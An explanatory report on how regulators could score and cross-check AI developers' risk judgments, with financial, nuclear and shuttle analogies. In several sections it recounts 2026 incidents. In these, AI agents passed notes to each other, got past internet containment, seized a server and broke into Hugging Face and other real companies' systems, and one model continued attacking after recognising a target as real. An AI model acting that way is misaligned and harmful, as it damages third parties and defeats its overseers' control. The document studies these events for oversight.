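Dividing every judgment by ten also divides the median by ten, so the ratios stay the same. This works for any factor k. If a developer's judgment is p and the peer median is m, then

(p / k) / (m / k) = p / m

The standard deviation of the logarithms stays at 0.50, and E is still the only outlier. In the earlier model of an answer, shared optimism lowers the case effect but does not change the developer effects or errors. More cases would improve the regulator's estimate of each developer effect but give no information about k, which could even differ between cases.

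The practical consequences can still be large. If a policy required stronger safeguards when a developer judged the risk to be above 0.3%, four of the five developers would need them under the original judgments and none under the lower ones.

A regulator that measured the spread in percentage points would see the standard deviation fall from 0.71 to 0.07, and might wrongly conclude that developers were agreeing more.

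The spread between estimates sets a minimum for how wrong at least one developer is. B's 2% and E's 0.1% are 20-fold apart, so whatever the true probability, at least one of them is off by a factor of about 4.5 or more. But the spread doesn't limit how large the errors can be, because all five estimates could be far too low.

Comparison can miss shared optimism even when some developers are more optimistic than others. Suppose five developers would agree if they were unbiased, but one judges the risk to be five times too low, three judge it ten times too low and one judges it 50 times too low. The regulator would see one developer at twice the median and one at a fifth of it. The first might look alarmist, although it too judges the risk to be too low.

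Bank researchers face the same limit. Firestone and Rezende wrote that they lacked the data to check whether most estimates were close to the true values, so the estimates from all nine of their banks could have been far too low.

If all developers are optimistic only about their own models, having them judge each other's models as well will reveal it. But optimism about AI in general would lower a developer's risk estimates for both its own models and its rivals', so even this test would miss it.

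### When everyone lacks the same evidence

Developers can share optimism without copying each other, because none of them has seen the event they are trying to predict. For example, before 2008, American mortgage lenders and analysts had plenty of data on borrowers who defaulted when house prices were rising, but little from periods when prices fell nationwide.

*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reviews what analysts at large financial firms wrote at the time. In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated losses on a pool of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. In their central scenario, house price growth slowed to 5% a year and the pool lost 5.6%. In a "meltdown", prices fell by 5% a year for three years and the pool lost 17.1%. The analysts understood quite well what falling prices would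 do, but they gave the meltdown only a 5% chance. National prices then fell by more than that scenario assumed.

One bad outcome does not prove that 5% was too low, since events with a 5% chance do happen. But Gerardi and colleagues found that other analysts had also understood how dangerous falling prices would be but considered a large fall unlikely. Comparing firms' loss models would not have revealed the problem if the models all used a similar assumption about house prices.

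Credit ratings were an equally unhelpful check. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis found in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A, its top rating, in 2006. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that, in the bundles of securitised debt it studied, the parts rated triple-A by both Moody's and its main competitor, Standard & Poor's, defaulted more often than those rated triple-A by only one of them.

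Their explanation was competition for customers. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other tended to raise its own rating beyond what its model supported. The second triple-A was therefore partly a response to the first, so investors who paid extra for two ratings got much less than two independent opinions.

AI developers are in a similar position to the mortgage analysts, because none of them has data from an AI-caused catastrophe. They could agree closely about how well a model finds software flaws and all be wrong about how quickly electricity companies would notice an attack. They also compete for the same customers, so a developer that judges a risk cautiously stands to lose more business when a rival's judgment is reassuring.

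### When a rival's release changes the calculation

Some developers' policies explicitly take competitors' actions into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

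A reasonable argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on a model prevent less harm if criminals can already use a similar model without them. But several developers can make this argument at once. If five developers each offered an equally capable and poorly protected model, each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would hardly change the risk, even though withdrawing all five would reduce it a great deal.

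OpenAI's conditions should prevent the worst version of this, in which companies take turns relaxing their safeguards. Two companies cannot each keep safeguards stricter than the other's, so this could not happen if both followed the same rule and judged each other correctly. But they would have to make those judgments largely from public evidence, and the word "meaningfully" leaves room for optimism. The clause may also change in the rewrite of the framework that Free Press Journal reported.

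Anthropic's policy also depends on competitors, but in the other direction. Some of its commitments apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic argues that keeping certain commitments when others don't could make it fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety.

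These clauses govern safeguards rather than risk judgments, so they don't show that either company is optimistic. But they can let one company's mistake spread to another. If developer A wrongly judges its model to be harmless and releases it with weak safeguards, developer B may count that release as part of the existing risk and relax its own safeguards too. A regulator who later compared A with B would find that they agree.

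### Four developers and one contractor

Developers also buy tests from the same firms. Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-6.2 Astra, has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In 2026, models from all four companies broke into real computer systems during Irregular's tests.

In the exercises, the models had to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. When a model came across a real company's system, it usually treated the system as part of the exercise.

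Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company name for one exercise without noticing that it matched a real website. Some models attacked that website and got into its database. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini guessed a password to a real company's service. Searches for the company's name also led Gemini to login details that other firms had left in public, and it used them to enter two more systems. Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service, but identified neither the model nor the victim (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*).

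Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and Google's from May, but Anthropic discovered the problem only in late July, and not by comparing its results with anyone else's. OpenAI had just disclosed the separate attack on the software platform Hugging Face, so Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems, about one in 23,500. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the misconfiguration until then.

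Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later (OpenAI, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*). Anthropic announced it publicly on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that whether people see four incidents or one affects how they interpret what happened. Four companies separately losing control of their models would suggest something about the models, whereas one badly configured test environment points to the management of a supplier.

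It is still disputed how far the cases were one incident. Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario and the disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic describes three different fictional scenarios, including one in which its model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, but the shared cause still makes the four companies' experiences poor checks on one another.

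The mistake shows that several companies can share a false and reassuring belief, in this case that their tests were sealed off from the internet. If a regulator had asked all four companies in June whether their tests were isolated, each would probably have confidently said yes. However, the mistake concerned the containment of a test, so it is not direct evidence that anyone judged a model's risk too low.

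A fault that lowered test scores could spread in the same way. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, and that its chief executive partly blamed time pressure for the incidents. If that were too little time to bring out a model's full ability, every client would receive a low score and could honestly report it.

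A government tester would not remove the dependence. In July, AISI deliberately gave models from OpenAI and another developer internet access, but did not tell them clearly how they could use it. It identified 19 actions beyond the intended limits, two by OpenAI's model and 17 by the other developer's. In one, OpenAI's model used an access token that the other developer's model had left in public, so the two sets of results were not independent of each other.

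A formula from statistics shows how much such dependence costs. If a fraction r of the variance in each developer's error comes from a common source, the average of n developers' judgments is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With five developers and r = 0.5, the result is 1.7, and even a thousand developers would be worth no more than two. The regulator can't estimate r from the judgments themselves, because the common part of the error moves all of them together. It can, however, ask each developer which contractors, benchmarks and datasets it used, and treat judgments that rely on the same ones as partly the same judgment.

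One advantage of a common supplier is that once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could warn its other customers within days. With four separate contractors, each developer might have had to find its own contractor's faults.

### How the comparison itself can cause herding

Article 78 guards against herd behaviour caused by supervisors' corrective action, but a bank or developer can also move towards the median without such action, because it faces the fewest questions there.

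Developers can become much more optimistic together through small steps that comparison doesn't detect. Suppose a regulator investigates any developer whose judgment is less than a third of the peer median, and all of them begin at 1%. The next year, each wants a lower figure and reports 0.4% on an equally dangerous case, expecting the others to stay at 1%. The median falls to 0.4% too, so nobody is investigated. If they repeat this, they report 0.16% the following year and 0.064% the year after that. Their judgments have then fallen more than 15-fold, though no developer has ever been an outlier.

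Real developers would probably not change their estimates so uniformly. A cautious one might stay at 1%, which would be 15 times the median, and might have to explain itself. That is the wrong outcome, since it is the only developer that has not changed its standards. A regulator can make it harder for estimates to drift by keeping the median secret until everyone has answered. It can also repeat a few old cases in disguise to check for drift. If developers now give 0.1% for a case they put at 1% three years ago, and no new evidence explains the change, their standards have slipped.

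### Anchors from outside the group

Repeating old cases would reveal a change in shared optimism, but not optimism that was there from the start. To detect that, the regulator needs a benchmark from outside the group. It can check old estimates against later events, or compare estimates with its own model, a standard formula, or the judgments of assessors who gain nothing from a low answer.

**The supervisor's own model.** In its annual stress tests, the US Federal Reserve describes a severe hypothetical recession, collects data on large banks' loans and estimates each bank's losses with its own models. If every bank halved its own loss estimates, the Federal Reserve's estimates would fall only to the extent that its data depended on the banks' opinions. A gap would open between the banks' estimates and the Federal Reserve's, even though the banks still agreed with each other.

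The supervisor's model can underestimate the same risks as the industry's, though. Before the 2008 crisis, the federal agency OFHEO ran a stress test on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the American mortgage market. The government had to take over both in September 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) identifies two faults in the test. OFHEO never updated its model of mortgage defaults while the test was in force, and its scenario for falling house prices was too mild. Each fault made the agency substantially underestimate losses.

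An AI regulator could make its own estimate for each reference case and withhold it until the developers had answered. It would need staff who could do the work, and it should revise its methods often. It should not base the estimate entirely on the developers' tests, or it would repeat any errors in them.

The Basel output floor limits the damage from shared optimism without detecting it or requiring supervisors to work out which banks were wrong. Suppose every bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 million under the standard weights and €80 million under its internal model. If all the banks halve their estimates, each model gives €40 million, but the floor holds each bank's total at 72.5% of the standard figure, or €72.5 million. Required capital falls by about 9% instead of 50%.

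The floor can also penalise accuracy, because a bank whose loans really justified €50 million would also have to use €72.5 million. The EBA raised similar concerns in its *Technical advice on benchmarking pursuant to Article 78(9) CRD* (2015), before the final agreement on the output floor. It had reservations about using the standard approach to judge whether internal models underestimated capital. Several national supervisors and most of the banks it consulted had objected, mainly because the standard weights respond so little to differences in risk. For trading positions, the EBA had already dropped the comparison. The standard charges looked low for a single position and large for a whole portfolio, because they gave little credit for offsetting positions, while internal models showed roughly the reverse.

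For loans, the EBA kept the standard approach as a reference but said supervisors should not treat it as a floor. It considered backtesting (checking old estimates against what then happened) or comparison with peers more appropriate at that stage. Of the two, only backtesting can reveal shared optimism. The EBA seems to have been aware that comparison with peers was not enough, since it wrote that supervisors should not rely on benchmarking alone and that a bank's validation results, especially its backtesting, should be the main evidence. It also accepted that floors would directly address underestimation if they met the Basel Committee's aims.

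A standard formula can also contain the error it is meant to prevent. From 2002, American rules gave mortgage securities with the top two ratings a risk weight of 20%, compared with 50% for most ordinary mortgages. The formula relied on credit ratings, so errors in the ratings carried over into the risk weights.

For AI, a floor might require certain safeguards for any model that completes a specified attack on a simulated network in at least half of its attempts, whatever the developer thinks of the risk. This rule would be crude, and the regulator would need to change the test as models improved, but a developer could not weaken it by interpreting the results optimistically.

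The outside assessors METR and AISI earn nothing from a model's release, so they lack the developers' most obvious reason for optimism. Irregular is a less clear case, because developers do not own it but are its customers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes it as a startup that top AI labs trusted to evaluate their models. A tester that depends on a developer for fees or access has some reason to avoid upsetting it.

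Even people with no stake in AI have underestimated its progress. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters with no connection to AI developers to predict how models would improve. As he reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), they predicted that the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems would be 12.7% by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%. They also expected too little progress on a broad test of knowledge and slightly too much on making image classifiers resistant to deliberate manipulation. All these errors would lead a risk assessor to expect models that are less capable or more robust than the real ones.

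The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar result in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). In 2022, it had asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, gave it 2.3%, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Comparing the two estimates in 2022 might have made the experts look excitable, because theirs was nearly four times as high.

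These forecasts concern ability rather than harm, and a few surprises do not prove a permanent bias, but they are a good reason not to treat outsiders' estimates as the truth. Outsiders are most useful when they bring different evidence, such as results from AISI's own cyber ranges. If they base their opinions on the developers' system cards, they may repeat the developers' mistakes even without sharing their incentives.

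### Can a regulator pay developers to tell the truth?

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a way to reward honest reports when nobody can check the answer. The method, called *peer prediction*, pays each person according to how well their report predicts somebody else's. It works because two people who honestly examine the same thing should see related evidence.

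Suppose two developers separately test a model that has a 50% chance of being dangerous. Each test gives the right result, "alarming" or "reassuring", 80% of the time. If one developer gets an alarming result, there is a 68% chance that the other does too. If the regulator pays each developer €100 for matching reports and the other developer is honest, telling the truth earns €68 on average and lying earns €32. Neither developer gains by being the only one to lie, so honesty is an equilibrium.

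Paying developers for agreement stops encouraging honesty when danger is rare. If only 5% of models are dangerous, a developer with an alarming result should still expect the other developer to get a reassuring one about 70% of the time, so it would earn more by hiding the alarm. Miller and colleagues solve this by treating each report as a forecast of the other developer's report. An alarming report counts as a forecast that the other developer has a 30% chance of reporting an alarm, and a reassuring report counts as a forecast of 21%. The organiser then pays using a scoring rule under which accurate probabilities earn the most, so developers again do better by reporting honestly. To calculate those percentages, however, the organiser must know how common dangerous models are and how reliable the tests are, and no AI regulator knows either.

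There is also a second equilibrium, in which both developers report "reassuring" whatever they find. Their reports then always match, so in the simple version each earns €100, compared with €68 for honest reporting. A developer that honestly reports an alarm while the other reports "reassuring" earns nothing. The more elaborate scoring rule does not remove this problem. Developers that already want low risk judgments would hardly need to conspire to reach this equilibrium.

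Later schemes make this harder by subtracting a reward for agreement between reports on unrelated cases, so a developer that calls every case "reassuring" gains nothing. But developers could still all copy their answers from the same low-effort benchmark, and those answers would vary from case to case and match perfectly across developers. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) found that when participants can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to get, an organiser may do better by checking some answers against the truth and not rewarding agreement.

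Peer prediction would reward developers only for reporting what they believe. If they all believed a faulty test, their honest reports would agree, and they would collect the full reward for a wrong answer. A regulator with money for incentives would do better to pay developers for finding abilities planted in models, because it knows those abilities are there.

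## How can past risk judgments be scored against later evidence?

Planted abilities give a regulator a known answer to compare against, but they mainly measure how well developers test. The regulator can check the rest of a risk judgment by *backtesting* it, which means comparing it with later events. This can also reveal optimism that developers share. If five developers all give a kind of event a 1% chance and it then happens in 20% of cases, all five estimates were too low, however closely they agreed.

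Banks can backtest against plenty of results, but a regulator would have to score AI developers mostly on events less serious than the catastrophes the developers assess.

### The traffic-light test for trading losses

The Basel Committee's best-known backtest checks banks' daily value-at-risk estimates, which losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the *breaches*, the days when the loss was larger than the estimate, over the past 250 trading days (about a year). A correct model should produce two or three breaches.

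| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Chance if the model is correct | Chance if losses exceed the estimate on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | Below 0.1% | 22% |

Banks with more breaches must hold more capital. Under the original 1996 rules, a bank's capital requirement was its modelled risk times a multiplier, which was 3 in the green zone and rose through the yellow zone to 4 in the red. The yellow zone is wide, covering five to nine breaches, because either a bad model or bad luck can produce that many. A correct model would do so about once in nine years.

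The test is fairly lenient. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. But with 250 results a year, a seriously optimistic model is unlikely to go undetected for long.

### Why the link between defaults matters so much

Loans are harder to backtest because a bank gets only one default rate a year for each group of borrowers. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, a staff paper of the European Banking Authority, examined loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 banks from 2017 to 2024. For each of the banks' rating grades and each year, the researchers checked whether the actual default rate was above a threshold based on the grade's probability of default (PD). If the grade has n borrowers, the simplest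 version is

threshold = PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) / n)

With the multiplier of 1.645, a correct probability of default (PD) has about a 5% chance of failing the test. For 200 borrowers and a PD of 5%, the threshold is 7.5%, or 15 defaults. Of 2,250 grades, 301 failed, and these held 16.7% of the lending.

The formula assumes that one company's default says nothing about another's. In reality, a recession hurts many companies at once, and one bad year often follows another. Both effects make extreme years more common even when the PD is right, so a fair test has to tolerate more defaults. The researchers repeated their test with different assumptions about how closely borrowers' fortunes move together in a year, and how much of one year's conditions carries over to the next:

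| Link between borrowers | Carry-over between years | Defaults tolerated among 200 borrowers (PD 5%) | Share of lending that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15 | 16.7% |
| 5% | 40% | 21 | 5.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 27 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 80% | 34 | 2.9% |

The same defaults therefore suggest that banks underestimated the risk on either a sixth of this lending or less than a thirtieth. Casellina and colleagues consider the lower figures more realistic. They took the 80% from earlier research, though their own data suggested about 40%, and they say eight years are too few to be sure.

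Ignoring the link produces many false alarms. In simulations of a grade with 10,000 borrowers, a PD of 5% and a link of 5%, the simple test rejected a correct PD 37% of the time. But allowing for the link makes understated PDs harder to detect. Suppose the true PD is 10% and the bank reports 5%. In a typical year, 20 of its 200 borrowers would default, which fails the simple test but passes the one that allows for the link, where the limit is 27.

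A pass or fail result also doesn't show how large the error was. One grade with about €29 billion of loans failed in 2023 with 166 defaults among 9,493 borrowers, and would have passed with four fewer defaults. Raising every failed probability of default just enough to pass would have lowered the banks' overall capital ratio by only 0.10 percentage points under the simple test, and by 0.04 points with a 5% link and 80% carry-over.

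Passing the test doesn't prove that an estimate was cautious either. *Proving prediction prudence* (Tasche, 2020) recommends also running the test in reverse, by assuming that the estimate is too low and checking whether the data rule this out. With 200 borrowers, a PD of 5% and independent defaults, the bank would need four defaults or fewer to show that its estimate was cautious. Five to 15 defaults wouldn't show whether the estimate was optimistic or cautious.

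AI incidents can also come in clusters, like the break-ins during Irregular's tests, so a regulator should not treat each one as independent evidence.

### Scoring a probability

To score forecasts of single events, a regulator could use the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose two developers forecast whether a model will complete each of five attacks on a simulated network:

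| Attack | Did the model succeed? | Developer A's forecast | A's penalty | Developer E's forecast | E's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.49 |
| 3 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 4 | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 5 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| **Average** | **60%** | **46%** | **0.11** | **21%** | **0.30** |

E would have scored better by forecasting 50% every time. The Brier score alone doesn't show the direction of the error, since a forecaster who overestimated the risk could also score 0.30. Comparing the average forecast with the model's success rate shows the direction. E's forecasts averaged 21%, but the model succeeded in 60% of cases. If E's forecasts had been right and the attacks independent, the chance of three or more successes would have been about 5%, so the five cases suggest that E was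 too optimistic but don't prove it.

Developers get the lowest expected penalty under this score by reporting what they believe. A developer that believes an event has a 20% chance expects a penalty of 0.16 if it reports 20%, and 0.18 if it reports 5%.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If a developer is systematically optimistic about risk, harms will happen more often than it forecast. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. A developer could give all five attacks a 60% chance of success and be perfectly calibrated if three succeeded, without knowing which ones would.

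The Brier score is weak for rare events, where AI risk judgments matter most. If an event really has a 1% chance, a developer that says 0.1% expects to score only 0.00008 worse than one that says 1%. A *logarithmic score* sets the penalty as the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability the developer gave to what happened. If the event occurs, the penalty is 2 points for saying 1% and 3 points for saying 0.1%. But if the event never occurs, no score can do much to distinguish the two forecasts.

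### Ten years without a catastrophe

Suppose five developers each operate for two years without causing a catastrophe. If each developer's risk is p per year and the years are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰. That is 0.90 if p is 1% and 0.35 if p is 10%.

The quiet record is only 2.6 times as likely under the lower risk. A regulator that started out thinking the two equally plausible should now give the lower one a 72% probability, leaving a 28% chance that the risk is ten times higher. It would need 31 quiet developer-years to become 95% sure of the lower risk. It would need about 325 to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 1% with the same confidence. By then the models would be completely different, so the early years would be weak evidence about the current ones.

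### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators have the same problem, since reactor cores rarely melt. The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to learn from *precursor events*, near misses or partial failures that give evidence about a rarer, worse event. Analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If a plant lost two of its three cooling systems and the third fails once in every 100 times it is needed, the event had a 1% chance of ending in core damage.

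The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as a precursor if its chance of leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the chance is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, down to a thin inner lining, which held. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

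Precursors can greatly change the overall estimate. A government-sponsored study in 1975 estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The first precursor study, published in 1982, found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979 and estimated the rate of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times higher. A few events accounted for most of that figure, including the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where part of the core melted. The industry's safety institute objected that the figure was much too high. Analysts still have to estimate how close each near miss came to severe core damage, but these estimates are easier to check than a single overall one.

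The Space Shuttle shows how counting successes and discounting near misses can mislead people about risk. Before Challenger broke up in January 1986, estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers, according to Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record gave little reason to prefer either estimate.

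Near the end of the space shuttle programme, NASA used its latest model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. The estimated chance of losing the shuttle was roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones, after many improvements. At 1 in 10, there was only an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so NASA had been lucky. Engineers had found heat damage to the booster seals on several of those flights, and a failed seal then destroyed Challenger. The people who built the later model knew how two shuttles had been lost, but NASA already had the evidence of seal damage before the Challenger accident.

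### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI also had a series of precursors in 2026. It tested models' hacking ability without the usual safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to keep the models off the open internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following history.

On 8 May, an *agent*, a model that acts on its own with software tools, could not reach some files it needed for a training task and tried, but failed, to get around the block. Within a week, agents were leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an instance of the note-passing and of forbidden internet access.

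A month later, agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The server failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they expected to find material that would help with their test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach a day later.

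Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight matters because the technical report lists the alerts that turned out to be important. To judge the staff fairly, a regulator would also need the alerts they correctly dismissed.

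Independent evidence about the early judgments is also scarce. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a separate analysis, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The history of May and June therefore comes from OpenAI.

These precursors could have exposed an optimistic estimate much faster than waiting for catastrophes. Suppose OpenAI had written down in April that its agents had a 1% chance each month of getting past the internet controls. The agents got past them in May and again in July. If the 1% were correct and the months were independent, the probability of escapes in at least two of three months would be about 0.03%. A regulator could have rejected the 1% estimate by the summer, but it would still have had to work out what the escapes implied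 for worse accidents.

### How long a harm can go unnoticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests, where it found the break-ins that had begun in April. The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and continued the attack. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it had identified a target as real in its reasoning.

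Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because it had wrongly told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. This explanation is reasonable for the internal model's run but less convincing for Opus 4.7.

For scoring, the delay in detection matters more than the cause. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office objects that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught it. Someone who scored Anthropic's safety record at the end of June would have recorded no break-ins and given a low forecast a good score.

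When detection is poor, a lack of reported incidents is even less informative. Suppose the yearly chance that a developer's models break into others' systems is 1% or 10%, but people notice only a third of the break-ins. The probability of ten developer-years without a reported break-in is then 0.97 at the lower risk and 0.71 at the higher one, a ratio of only 1.4.

### What the developers had written

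Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk, the danger from its models' own unwanted actions, form the longest series to check. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that the risk of such actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) used almost the same words for sabotage by its models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) judged the risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

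The rating in the June system card for Mythos 5 was also "very low". Anthropic raised it to "low" in its next Risk Report, in August, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic also claimed in April that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research disputes whether Anthropic's assessment was reliable enough to support that claim.

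Anthropic's February rating for known biological and chemical weapons depended partly on classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' exchanges for eleven months, ending in April 2026. They were therefore off for contractors when Anthropic gave the rating.

An earlier judgment was probably too cautious. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse such as fake news. It released larger and larger versions over the year, and published the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

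| Judgment | Later evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June 2026: stopping the hacking test is not required | Agents kept control of the server until it failed on 4 July | Too optimistic |
| OpenAI, 7 July 2026: testing can resume (implied by its decision) | Agents reached the internet the next day | Too optimistic |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 system card: "treating" the model as High for cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach, though another model did most of it | Held up, or too low |
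| Anthropic, until July 2026: the test machines have no internet access | Some had access from April or earlier | Wrong, in the reassuring direction |
| Anthropic, February 2026: Opus 4.6 is "far from being able to fully automate" research | METR agreed, after criticising the evidence | Held up |
| Anthropic, February 2026: risk from known weapons is "very low but not negligible" | Filters were off for contractors | Evidence weaker than it looked; result unknown |
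| Anthropic, February 2026: sabotage risk is "very low but not negligible" | No catastrophe; rating raised in August | Cannot be scored |
| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview has no unknown dangerous tendencies | July's disclosure concerned other models | Cannot be scored |
| OpenAI, August 2026: cannot rule out that Astra is Critical for cyber | OpenAI judged on 1 September that it was | Held up |
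| OpenAI, February 2019: the full GPT-2 is too risky to publish | No strong evidence of misuse by November | Probably too cautious |

This table can't be used to calculate a rate of optimism. Several rows were included because something went wrong, and nobody has a complete list of judgments that proved right. The evidence also varies in quality. For example, OpenAI's confirmation of its own suspicion about Astra is a weaker check than METR's review of Opus 4.6.

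The clearest errors were in practical decisions about whether a test was under control. Most of the formal ratings of catastrophic risk were too vague to score, so the lack of clear errors among them does not mean that later events supported them.

### Words that no event can contradict

On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, which had called the alignment risk "low" where the body called it "very low". This was a drafting error, but no later event could have shown which version was right. February's Risk Report also uses these labels loosely. Its table rates three of the four main risks "very low", some with a qualification, while the text below the table calls all four "low".

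The change in August is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims together still implied a very low risk, and the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. The definition of the risk may also have changed. February's version included inadvertent tampering by a model, while thezvi writes that August's excludes honest mistakes. A scorer who places the two ratings on one scale could therefore be comparing different risks.

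February's rating would have been hard to score even if it had been a number. Anthropic was concerned with sabotage that raised the chance of a later global catastrophe, for example by half, and nobody could observe that increase. The regulator would instead have to score an observable intermediate step, such as a model secretly altering the results of safety research.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

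A risk judgment can also prompt actions that make it look wrong. If a developer announces that its model could help attack power grids, adds strong safeguards and then sees no attacks, the warning may have been mistaken, or the safeguards may have prevented the attacks. The staged release of GPT-2 has the same ambiguity, since the delay gave other people time to prepare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents. Because of the pause, nobody will find out what would have happened if that training had continued.

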